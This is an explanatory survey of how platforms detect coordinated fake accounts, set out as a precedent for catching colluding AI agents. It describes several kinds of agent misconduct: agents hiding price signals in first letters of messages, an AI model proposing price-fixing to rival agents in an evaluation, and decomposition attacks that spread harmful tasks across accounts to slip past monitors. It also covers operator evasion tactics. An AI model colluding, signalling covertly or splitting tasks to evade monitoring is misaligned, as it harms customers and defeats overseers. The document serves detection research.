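# Detecting coordinated accounts and divided tasks, and what it teaches about catching AI collusion

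## Coordinated accounts, divided tasks and colluding AI agents

Online services deal with several kinds of abuse in which no single account, message or request breaks a rule by itself. On social media, the best-known kind is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Companies that sell access to AI models face divided-task abuse, in which someone pursues a harmful goal through requests that each look harmless. A newer worry is AI collusion, in which two or more AI agents (systems that act on someone's behalf, for instance by sending messages or running software) coordinate against the rules or interests of those they work for.

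In July 2018 a Facebook Page called "Resisters" was organising a protest in Washington. Its administrators were fake, but they had persuaded the administrators of five legitimate Pages to co-host the event, and more than 600 people had said they would come. Facebook (2018) disabled the event and removed the Page together with 31 other Pages and accounts. A divided task can be mundane. In an example from *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), attackers who wanted a remote job under a fake identity asked an AI model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants also do. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies AI collusion in a simulated market, where one seller used the first letter of otherwise normal-looking messages to tell the other seller whether to keep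 or lower its price.

Each part of these schemes looks acceptable alone, and the harm comes from combining the parts. An inspector who examines them one at a time, however carefully, will miss the harm, so the inspector first has to work out which parts belong together.

### Why platforms judge conduct

After the 2016 US presidential election, three members of Facebook's security staff described "false amplifiers", inauthentic accounts that act together to manipulate political discussion, in *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). They looked for these accounts through patterns of activity, such as repeated posting of the same material or odd jumps in volume, without assessing the content of the posts. By mid-April 2017, recent improvements to this approach had let Facebook act against more than 30,000 fake accounts in France.

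The phrase "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" dates from the Resisters statement of 31 July 2018. A definition followed some months later, according to the research survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026). The definition covered any group of people or Pages "working together to mislead others on who they are or what they are doing". In October 2019 Facebook narrowed the term to operations in which fake accounts play a central part.

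The current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of accounts, Pages or other assets controlled by the same person or people, who aim to deceive Meta or its users or to escape enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a "particularly sophisticated" form of this, in which false identities are central and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so a network with no political aim can now qualify.

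None of these versions depends on what the accounts post. Gleicher (2019), writing as Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained why in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. He said that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if a genuine audience shared it. Networks run for money were similar. In October 2018, Facebook removed 559 Pages and 251 accounts for persistent spam and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and described such networks' posts as "often indistinguishable from legitimate political debate" (Facebook, 2018). A rule about content would have either missed this material or also caught many sincere people.

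A platform that judges conduct also doesn't have to name a culprit. In the Resisters case, Facebook knew that an account of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind much of the abuse around the 2016 election, had been an administrator of the Page for seven minutes. Facebook considered this too little evidence to blame the agency publicly, but it could still remove the accounts because its rule concerned what they had done. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) reports that the company had counted more than 150 such campaigns in more than 50 countries by May of that year.

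Conduct is still not a neutral standard. The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in a Slate article, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), that defining either coordination or inauthenticity involves a value judgment and that both are "matters of degree". Much ordinary online activity involves some planning with others and some attempt to game the ranking algorithms, so somebody has to decide how much of each to allow.

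### Coordination without deception

Facebook's term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" combines two properties that can occur separately. In June 2020 many teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and later cancelled, which inflated the expected attendance and left an embarrassing number of empty seats. The campaign was coordinated, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook users. Examples of inauthentic behaviour without coordination are even easier to find, such as one person using a single invented profile.

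Neither property determines whether anyone is harmed. Mannocci and colleagues point to people in the Arab Spring movements who hid their identities to avoid surveillance and reprisals, and to hate groups that organise openly. Facebook addressed the second kind in 2021 with a rule on "coordinated social harm", which covers networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its policies and cause harm. Platforms have not agreed on how to classify campaigns. Google and Twitter both labelled Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against the Hong Kong pro-democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit considered it low-quality, one-sided content that did not break its rules.

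For this reason the survey splits the analyst's work into detection and characterisation. The analyst first looks for groups in the visible record of actions, then tries to work out who the members are and what they want, which they may be hiding. A statistical method that finds fifty accounts acting alike has completed only the detection step, and the fifty could be a troll farm or a fan club. The same caution applies even more to AI agents, since people often deploy them to work together.

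### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Researchers usually call divided-task abuse a decomposition attack. The attacker splits a harmful task into subtasks that each look benign, has a capable model answer them separately, and combines the answers. Software can do the splitting. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) reviews work by Glukhov and colleagues showing that a weaker model can delegate benign-looking subtasks to a stronger model with safety training. The attacker can then use the stronger model's skill without revealing the goal to it. This helps the attacker only if the weaker model could not do the whole task alone, so *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* calls for tests with tasks too hard for the weaker model.

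Someone dividing a task can go further and spread the subtasks over several user accounts, each with its own AI agent. The problem then looks a lot like Facebook's, with one hidden controller behind many accounts and nothing objectionable in any single transcript.

The usual defence is a stateless monitor, which judges each request or step by itself. It will rightly pass the fake applicant's cover letter, because the letter itself is fine. A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones, possibly from other sessions or accounts. In the experiments of *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), attacks spread over several accounts could take more than twice as many actions before detection when they faced standard monitors. But a stateful monitor has to identify which requests belong together, so someone who opens accounts that the service cannot link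 removes much of its advantage.

### Three forms of AI collusion

Collusion between AI agents has no settled definition. Foxabbott and colleagues propose that agents collude when they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) gives a counterexample, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on another AI company. No agent ended up worse off, but none was obviously better off either. A definition based on the rules and interests of the people the agents work for handles that case, regardless of what the agents gained.

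In the simplest form of collusion, agents coordinate openly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, proposed common price levels to rival agents in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench evaluation and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". Although price-fixing enriches the business an agent works for, it counts as collusion here because in a real market it would break rules that bind the business. Open coordination leaves a plain-language record that someone monitoring the channel can find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that developers who train agents against what the monitor catches give them an incentive to collude in less visible ways.

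Researchers worry most about a less visible method, covert coordination, in which agents hide signals to each other inside something innocent, such as the choice of a word, the topic of a message, the size of a bid or the timing of an action. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. Denamganaï's first-letter code is a very simple example, yet someone who did not already suspect a code would not find it even by reading every message carefully.

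Agents can also come to act alike without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high just by watching one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which were older than today's language models. Margins in markets with two or three competitors then rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit channel for communicating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a similar result from simulations by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, in which independent learning programs in a standard pricing game systematically learned to charge more than competition would allow.

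Whether this last form counts as collusion is disputed. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* restricts collusion to agents that actively communicate, explicitly or implicitly, and treats anything else as mere coordination or cooperation. The narrower definition has some merit, because an investigator who finds similar behaviour but no message has much less evidence. But customers pay the higher price whether or not the agents exchanged messages, so a survey of detection methods has to cover this form too.

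### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 fake accounts and 1,000 genuine ones, and flags 80 of the fake and 50 of the genuine. Its detection rate, the share of fake accounts it flags, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of genuine accounts it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is 80 out of 130, or about 62%. Precision falls as fake accounts become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

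Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring that choice. It is the probability that the detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

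### The claimed precedent

Trust and safety is the profession that developed inside platforms to deal with abuse, and some of its members think AI developers are about to relearn what they already know. Alex Stamos, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and was Facebook's chief security officer at the time of the Resisters takedown, now teaches the subject at Stanford. His lecture slides, *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), credit the trust-and-safety community with "decades of operational experience" in problems that the AI safety field "is just discovering". Vykhrest (2025) makes the case at more length in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. The techlash was the public backlash against technology companies around 2018. Vykhrest, who has worked on platform safety at TikTok and elsewhere, draws five lessons from it: treat safety as a social as well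 as a technical matter, build it in from the start, be open about failures, prepare for unintended harms, and involve the people affected.

This is sensible advice, but it is mostly about how to run an organisation. Neither the slides nor the essay shows that a method for finding linked accounts would find colluding agents. Stamos's own classification also suggests a limit, because it places trust and safety under misuse, where a human uses AI as a tool, and puts harm caused by the AI system itself under a separate heading. Divided-task abuse is a form of misuse, but collusion between agents mostly isn't. Vykhrest grants that frontier models bring new technical challenges, including autonomous systems. So the claim that needs testing is more specific than the one its advocates make. It is that what platforms and AI providers have learned about coordinated accounts and divided tasks is a useful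 precedent for catching AI agents that collude.

The main reason for doubt is that platforms faced human operators with many accounts. Weedon and colleagues observed that most false amplification came from coordinated people with language skills and some knowledge of local politics, and little from automation. Such people make mistakes, and the seven-minute administrator was one of the mistakes that led Facebook to the rest of the Resisters network. They also stand out among millions of users who mostly act independently. Mannocci and colleagues collect working definitions of coordination, one of which is a "surprising lack of independence" between users.

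Instances of one AI model (running copies, each with its own task and context) share the same training, so a lack of independence between them is hardly surprising. They may well respond to the same situation in the same way without communicating. Even a little shared knowledge may produce the pattern that detectors look for. Orlando and colleagues simulated influence campaigns run by AI agents. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an online overview of recent research, the agents that only knew who their teammates were left traces nearly identical to those of agents that had deliberated together.

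Identity is also a problem. A platform can ban an account and hope that its owner will find it hard to build up a new one. Idowu and colleagues, who take their precedents from cartel law rather than social media, note that a developer can very easily fork, slightly alter or restart an agent, and that nobody has settled when the result counts as a new agent. Platforms also spend much of their effort on showing that apparently separate accounts have one controller. A company that runs a thousand instances of its own model already knows that it controls them all, but must still find out whether any of them have colluded.

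## How platforms find accounts that act together

A platform usually starts with the records it has on each account. These can include the device, network address, and email address or phone number used to register, and the payment card used to buy any advertising. Any of these can link supposedly unrelated accounts. Forty accounts opened on one phone in an afternoon probably belong to one operator, and so do ten Pages whose advertising is charged to one card. But families share devices and cards, and a university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one network address. Operators know platforms keep these records, so they rent addresses that look like household connections, register from many devices and pay through intermediaries.

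Platforms keep most of this data private. Published research therefore relies mainly on what outsiders can see, which is profiles and posts.

### One account's behaviour over time

Researchers can write an account's public history as a string of symbols. In the BLOC framework (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization), T stands for an original post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. The string p.T.r describes an account that replied, posted and then reposted, with long pauses in between. A second alphabet records what the posts contain, such as text, links, hashtags or images. Researchers can build such strings for any site that records user actions. *Beyond Content* (2026) adapts the encoding to Reddit and adds symbols for the time between actions.

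*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) uses BLOC strings to measure how much an account's behavior changes. It cuts each string into segments of, for example, four actions, and compares each segment with the one before it or with everything before it, using two measures of distance.

One measure counts the symbols in each segment and subtracts the cosine similarity of the counts from 1. Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists of counts entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It equals 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose one segment holds two posts, a repost and a reply, and the next holds four reposts. If we count single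 symbols, the cosine similarity is 4 / (√6 × 4), or about 0.41, and the distance is about 0.59.

The other measure uses file compression. If C(s) is the size of string s after compression, the distance between two segments is

[C(both segments joined) − the smaller of C(first) and C(second)] / the larger of C(first) and C(second).

When the second segment repeats the first, the joined string compresses to a size only slightly larger than that of one compressed segment, so the distance is close to 0.

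For each account, the researchers sorted the distances between action segments into ten bins, did the same for content, and trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. Human accounts in their data mostly changed a little, with distances between 0.1 and 0.3. Automated accounts varied more. Some hardly changed, and others changed drastically, possibly because an owner had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same influence campaign had similar distributions, which differed from those of other campaigns.

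This gives an analyst something to look for without knowing in advance what the accounts will post. But repetition often has an innocent cause, and the researchers' own example of a repetitive string comes from the Fox News account. In some campaigns, including one each from Venezuela and Uganda, accounts switched between posting, reposting and replying much as ordinary users do. Ariyarathne and colleagues note that some campaigns employ real people, who are harder to distinguish from ordinary users. In these cases, an analyst has to look at the accounts as a group.

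### Friendships and repeated actions

Two methods from the early 2010s show how platforms made that move. The first, SybilRank, is named after "Sybils", a computer security term for false identities that one attacker controls. An attacker can create unlimited friendships among fake accounts but has more trouble getting real people to accept their friend requests, so few friendships should connect fake accounts to genuine ones.

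Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) put this idea to work in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*. The platform chooses some accounts that its staff know to be genuine and divides a fixed amount of trust among them. At every step, each account passes on all its trust in equal shares to its friends. The new trust of account v is therefore

the sum, over all friends u of v, of (u's trust at the previous step / u's number of friends).

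SybilRank stops spreading trust early, after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. By then trust has spread through the genuine part of the network, but little has crossed the few friendships that lead to the fakes. If the spreading continued indefinitely, each account's trust would become proportional to its number of friends, so a fake account would have as much as a genuine one with the same number. The platform divides each account's trust by its number of friends, to avoid penalising people with few, and inspects the lowest-ranked accounts first.

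Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, tried SybilRank. Its staff found that about 90% of the 200,000 accounts ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension. By contrast, only about 5% of the accounts they inspected after user reports were fake. But the method depends on people being careful about whom they befriend, and it has trouble with hijacked accounts, which keep the friends their rightful owners made.

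SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues described in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014), ignores friendships and looks at actions. Operators have limited equipment and customers to satisfy, so their accounts tend to do the same things at about the same time, again and again. SynchroTrap treats two actions as a match if they have the same target, such as a Page that both accounts liked, and fall within a set time window. The similarity of two accounts is the Jaccard index,

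matching actions / all distinct actions of the two accounts together.

If two accounts each liked 20 Pages and 15 of the likes match, their similarity is 15 / (20 + 20 − 15), or 0.6. The system links accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a possible campaign. Within one month of use at Facebook and Instagram, it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. An operator can evade a fixed time window by spreading the actions out, but that slows the service, and someone who has promised thousands of likes by tomorrow may not be able to wait.

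### From traces to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes SynchroTrap and several other methods as special cases of one four-step procedure. The procedure assumes that authentic users act somewhat independently, so it looks for accounts that are surprisingly alike. Copies of one AI model would not have that independence.

Analysts first choose a behavioural trace, which requires a guess about how the operator works. Someone promoting a website will leave shared links, and someone running accounts with software may leave matching posting times. Usernames and profile pictures can also be traces. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X, similarly sorts the signals researchers use into shared objects, patterns of behaviour and times of activity. Analysts then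 drop accounts with very little activity, because two accounts that each shared a single link can match perfectly by accident.

In the second step, the analyst builds a network that links each account to the traces it left. The third step turns this into a similarity network, in which accounts are linked to each other and the weight of a link measures how alike they are. The analyst usually removes the weak links at this stage. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for clusters, most simply by treating each set of accounts connected by the remaining links as a cluster.

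Pacheco's group tried the procedure on five sets of Twitter data, each with a different trace:

- **Usernames.** The team found 7,879 accounts that had used a name also used by another account. Six of them rotated seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and posed as fundraisers for both political sides.
- **Images.** In posts about the Hong Kong protests, the team compared the colours of pictures, so that cropped or brightened copies still matched. It found 315 accounts in three clusters, one of which supported the protests and two of which opposed them.
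- **Hashtag sequences.** Around the 2018 US midterm elections, 1,809 accounts had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags as another account on the same day.
- **Reposts.** Two groups had reposted much the same messages about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. One group supported the organisation and the other attacked it.
- **Posting times.** The team looked for accounts promoting cryptocurrencies in the same half-hours, a sign that someone may be inflating a price before selling. It found such groups, along with many spam and advertising accounts that were coordinated but had nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

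A platform that looked only for bots would have missed many of the accounts in these clusters. The team could run a bot detector on three of the five datasets, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts got scores typical of humans.

The method found groups on both sides of the White Helmets and Hong Kong disputes, so someone still has to inspect the groups by hand, as the team recommends, before deciding whether they are malicious.

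### Why rare traces count for more

A link shared by two accounts is much stronger evidence of coordination if it leads to an obscure page than if it leads to the day's biggest news story, which many unrelated accounts also post. Most similarity networks therefore weight each trace, such as a link, by its rarity. The usual scheme is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies the number of times an account used a trace by the logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to accounts that used it.

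In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accounts, each rare link was posted by 5 accounts and each popular link by 500. Anna and Ben have three rare links in common, and each has also posted one popular link that the other has not. Carla and David have three popular links in common, and each has also posted one rare link that the other has not.

Without weights, both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.75, because each person posted four links, three of which the other person in the pair also posted.

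Now weight every link by ln(1,000 / number of posters). A rare link gets ln(200), about 5.30, and a popular one gets ln(2), about 0.69. For Anna and Ben, the similarity becomes

3 × 5.30² / (3 × 5.30² + 0.69²) = 84.2 / 84.7 ≈ 0.99.

For Carla and David it becomes

3 × 0.69² / (3 × 0.69² + 5.30²) = 1.44 / 29.5 ≈ 0.05.

The weighting separates Anna and Ben, who are worth investigating, from a pair who probably read the same newspapers. It doesn't prove that Anna and Ben are conspiring, because they might belong to the same small club and have got all three links from its website.

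Investigators must also decide how strong a link between accounts must be to keep it. Pacheco's group kept the strongest 1% of links in the image study and the strongest 0.5% in the studies of reposts and posting times. A percentile cutoff is easy to apply without labelled examples, but it always keeps some links, even if no accounts are coordinating. It also doesn't show how much similarity would arise by chance, and the group left a formal test of that to future work.

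### Filtering links or pruning accounts

For years researchers had to choose such cut-offs without knowing the right answer, until Twitter released the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in influence operations. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used this archive to test the standard methods. It combined 49 million tweets from operations linked to China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela with tweets from ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time.

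The first method tested was link filtering, in which the analyst removes weak links and flags any account that still has a link. The table gives the average AUROC for five signals, first with thresholds from earlier studies and then with the thresholds that worked best on the labelled data.

| Signal | Earlier thresholds | Best thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Posting the same hashtag sequence | 0.59 | 0.68 |
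| Reposting the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Reposting the same users very quickly | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Posting similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

These results are poor, since guessing would score 0.5. Even the right-hand column overstates what an investigator could achieve on a new campaign, because there would be no labels for finding the best threshold. The earlier thresholds were mostly stricter than the best ones, so they avoided flagging innocent users but missed many of the accounts that Twitter had identified.

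Luceri's team proposed to prune accounts instead of links. Link filtering asks whether an account closely resembles at least one other account. But two friends with the same habits would pass that test, while a troll with a moderate resemblance to forty other trolls might fail it. The team therefore scored each account by its eigenvector centrality, which is high when an account has links to many accounts that themselves have high scores. In an unweighted network, the score of account i satisfies

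score of i = (1/λ) × the sum of the scores of all accounts linked to i,

where λ is a constant, the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. A computer can find the scores by giving every account the same number, replacing each number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, rescaling, and repeating until the proportions stop changing. The analyst then drops the accounts with low scores.

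With both methods tuned for precision, pruning accounts raised precision by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the detection rate stayed about the same. However, the method can miss small campaigns. If a network consists of separate parts, the formula concentrates the scores in the part with the largest eigenvalue, so a small campaign with no links to a bigger one can score close to zero.

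No single signal worked well for every operation. The link-sharing network contained 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while the repost network contained 59% of the Russian accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. So the team combined the networks, linking two accounts if any of the five signals did. The combined network contained between 84% and 97% of the accounts in each operation. Pruning it gave an average AUROC of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.76. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only if both are.) With a strict cut-off, precision exceeded 99%, but more accounts were missed.

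A classifier can do better where labelled examples exist. The team trained a standard classifier on 128 numbers representing each account's position in the combined network. It reached an average AUROC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. With all the countries mixed together, its precision was 0.95 and it found 70% of the accounts.

The method would probably do worse in practice. The labels come from Twitter, which never fully explained how it identified the accounts, so the scores measure agreement with Twitter's judgement and leave out any campaign that Twitter missed. Twitter released every post by the removed accounts, but the researchers had at most 100 posts from each ordinary user. In the Chinese data this comes to roughly 2,700 tweets per removed account and 46 per ordinary one. An account with more recorded posts has more chances to resemble others, so the method may have partly detected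 how much data each account had. The removed accounts also made up 39% of the data for Egypt and the Emirates. They would be far rarer on a live platform, so precision would be lower.

### Searching the 2024 US election

Researchers soon applied these methods to unlabelled campaigns. In *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024) collected 17.8 million tweets from May to July 2024 about the US presidential election. They built a similarity network from shared links and kept the 34 accounts above the 99th percentile of centrality in May.

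They had no list of known coordinated accounts to compare these accounts with, so they read the profiles. Fifteen of the 34 used the same sentence in their biographies, with the same spelling mistake. The accounts promoted a YouTube channel and several mock news sites, four of which had identical content. These matches are good evidence of coordination because the method had not used the biographies or the content of the sites. By 25 October 2024, X had suspended eight of the accounts and restricted two more.

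The evidence about missed accounts is much weaker. Reading the profiles of 34 flagged accounts can show that the flags were right, but not how many other coordinated accounts were among the remaining 2.7 million users.

Campaigns also move between platforms, so no single company can see a whole campaign. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) compared election posts on X, Facebook and Telegram from May and June 2024. A link is the same on every platform, so the study connected accounts across platforms when they shared similar sets of links. It left out accounts that had shared fewer than ten different links, and discarded links that were very rare or very common.

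Nobody had tested suitable thresholds for Telegram or Facebook, so the team combined link filtering with account pruning and chose the thresholds based on the network's structure. They tightened both thresholds step by step and measured the density of each remaining group, meaning the share of possible links that exist. They set the thresholds at the point where the density of even the least dense group rose sharply. This is deliberately cautious, since every other surviving group is at least as dense as that one.

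The study found accounts systematically promoting Russian-affiliated media across Telegram and X. Neither company could have seen the whole pattern in its own data. The team did not compare text across platforms, because Telegram chat messages and X posts differ too much in length and style.

Coordination is harder to detect on TikTok. Its feed recommends videos mainly according to what users watch and like, so an account can reach a large audience without friends or followers, and there is little reposting to analyse. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2026), Luceri, Salkar and colleagues examined 1.35 million election videos posted by 362,000 users from August to October 2024. They adapted the older signals and added new ones for speech and images.

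Hashtag sequences worked well for finding coordinated accounts. In August they led to 68 accounts that had used identical sequences, one of which appeared in 624 video descriptions. All 68 usernames began with the name of the same presidential candidate, and the videos had the same watermark. In September hashtag sequences led to a completely different group of 68 accounts, 21 of which had names made up of "user" and a long number.

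The researchers looked for accounts that linked to the same web domains and found 16 in August and 33 in September, all promoting a film about another candidate. When they looked for synchronised posting, they found a wider set of accounts from that campaign, including some that had posted no link. They also found groups selling political merchandise, promoting stocks and collecting donations for families in Gaza.

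Other signals did not reveal convincing clusters of accounts. TikTok users can place their own video beside or after someone else's (a Duet or a Stitch) and reply to comments with a video, but these features did not help because ordinary users constantly use them to argue about popular videos. Comments did not help either, because people commenting on the same video tend to say similar things.

The results for speech depended on how strict the match had to be. In Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the study with fewer videos, the researchers transcribed the soundtracks and looked for roughly similar wording within a day, but found nothing useful. For the published version, they required that the same two accounts post videos with identical speech in the same second at least twice. This rule found 102 accounts in August, all with the second candidate's name in their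 usernames. In September it found 42 more, whose videos often used what appeared to be a synthetic copy of the first candidate's voice. Such a strict rule rarely flags accounts by accident, but an operator can evade it by posting the videos a second apart.

### Time and several signals together

Fixed time windows have an obvious weakness. If the window is five minutes, a gap of four minutes counts fully and a gap of six counts for nothing. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the window with a weight that fades gradually. For one type of action, such as using a hashtag, the strength of the link between two accounts is

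the sum, over every shared item k and every time gap Δt, of e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of accounts that used item k. Each gap runs from one account's action to the other's next matching action. The constant β sets how fast the evidence fades.

Suppose β halves the weight for every ten minutes between posts, and two accounts use a hashtag that five accounts used in total. If they post ten minutes apart, the match adds 0.5 / 4, or 0.125, to their link. If they post an hour apart, it adds about 0.004. If 501 accounts had used the hashtag, a ten-minute gap would have added only 0.001. Repeated matches add up, so two accounts that keep using the same rare hashtags hours apart can still build a strong link.

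The second change was to keep reposts, hashtags, mentions and web links as separate layers of one network. Iannucci's team gave each layer its own β and searched for clusters across all four. Earlier researchers, including Luceri's team, merged several networks into one by linking accounts that match on any signal. Iannucci's team points out that an operator can dilute a merged network by having the accounts like or follow hundreds of random people, which links them to innocent users and hides the real group. With separate layers, an account that adds random noise to one layer still stands out in another.

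In simulations, the method also handled accounts that took turns being active. On a single layer, it split one such group in two because the halves were rarely active together. Adding layers allowed it to identify them as one group.

The team then compared 20 methods and variants on 26 labelled datasets, ranking the methods by weighted precision, a score that favours large, mostly correct clusters and gives no credit for single accounts. The four-layer method had the best average rank, 3.12, just ahead of an older method that detects synchronised mentions of the same users, at 3.38. A version of BLOC that needs no labelled examples averaged 8.23. Counting shared reposts came last, at 15.35.

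The lead is narrow, and the team designed the measure themselves. When they averaged over all six measures, synchronised mentions came first, at 4.74, and the four-layer method second, at 5.10. Some single layers were also better at recovering a whole campaign in one cluster, because searching across layers sometimes split it. The stronger argument for the method is practical, because nobody knows at the start of a new campaign which signal the operator will leave behind. Methods that relied on one signal did very badly when a campaign didn't show it. Those that relied on shared reposts, for example, failed on the Iranian campaigns.

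### How operators break the signals

Copied text used to be the easiest sign of coordination to find, but it is much less useful now that software can rewrite messages. Pacheco's group expected operators to paraphrase their messages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and suggested looking at hashtags instead, since a campaign needs them to reach its audience. Their largest cluster on a single day supported the idea. It contained 404 accounts whose users had an app that posted varied messages for gun control on their behalf, with the same hashtags in the same order. The users may well have been sincere supporters, one of the innocent groups that such methods can flag.

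Analysts can respond to paraphrasing by comparing what posts mean instead of how they are worded. Current methods use a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even when they share few words. But genuine supporters of a candidate also say much the same thing. In the Twitter archive, similar text was the weakest of the five signals, with an AUROC of 0.52 at the best threshold, and nearly all of those tweets were older than today's language models. Paraphrasing makes an already difficult choice of threshold harder, because a threshold loose enough to catch reworded posts also flags sincere people who agree with each other.

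Platforms can't reliably find coordinated accounts just by looking for AI-written text. In the study of X, Facebook and Telegram, coordinated accounts used AI-written text significantly more than other accounts did on Telegram, but less on Facebook.

Accounts that vary their text can still differ from human users in other ways. Ariyarathne's group examined 1,140 accounts that promoted cryptocurrency scams with posts written by ChatGPT. The accounts switched between posting, reposting and replying much as people do, but they varied the type of content in their posts more than human users did. An operator who learned of this could presumably keep the mix of links, hashtags and images steadier.

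Hashtags are just as easy to vary. One group of TikTok accounts shortened and reordered a sequence of hashtags that other accounts supporting the same candidate had posted, so an exact comparison would have missed the connection. They were also posting within minutes of each other, which exposed them. The accounts promoting the film used no hashtags.

Sound and images can be mixed in the same way. Some TikTok accounts reused a soundtrack with new images, or reused images with a new voice. One group used nine kinds of synthetic voice. Another put clips of political debates on the left half of the screen and unrelated footage, such as chocolate-making, on the right, which may confuse software that compares whole frames. An analyst can still find a match by comparing sound and images separately.

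Operators can also give each group of accounts its own tactic, so a platform that detects one tactic finds only the group using it. In the TikTok study, different signals exposed mostly different accounts, even within the campaign for one candidate.

Shared destinations are harder to avoid, because an operator who wants visitors or money has to send people somewhere. The film's promoters used slightly different web domains, but all of them led to the same page, so following the links was enough to connect the promoters. Many of the accounts collecting for Gaza had separate PayPal links, but some reused the same one. An operator who only wants to spread an opinion has no such destination and can vary the wording, pictures and timing.

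## Telling coordination from coincidence

A similarity network shows which accounts act alike, but sincere people act alike too. Fans repost the same singer, activists agree on a hashtag and a time to use it, and thousands of strangers share an article within minutes of its publication. According to Mannocci and colleagues, legitimate online coordination also includes boycotts and public institutions aligning their messages during an emergency. All this activity can leave the same traces as a covert campaign, even when no one is hiding anything.

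### Legitimate groups that resembled campaigns

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a program to recognise state-backed campaigns on Twitter, then examined the ten days on which it most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. On three of those days the community was reacting to an event: members of the US Congress to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency that month, and British members of Parliament to Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no such event for the other seven days, which had fairly little coordinated activity of any kind.

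Activists can cause the same confusion. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) describes a strongly coordinated community, B60, whose more coordinated members were less likely to have been suspended by Twitter. The study takes this as a hint that B60 was an authentic grassroots initiative.

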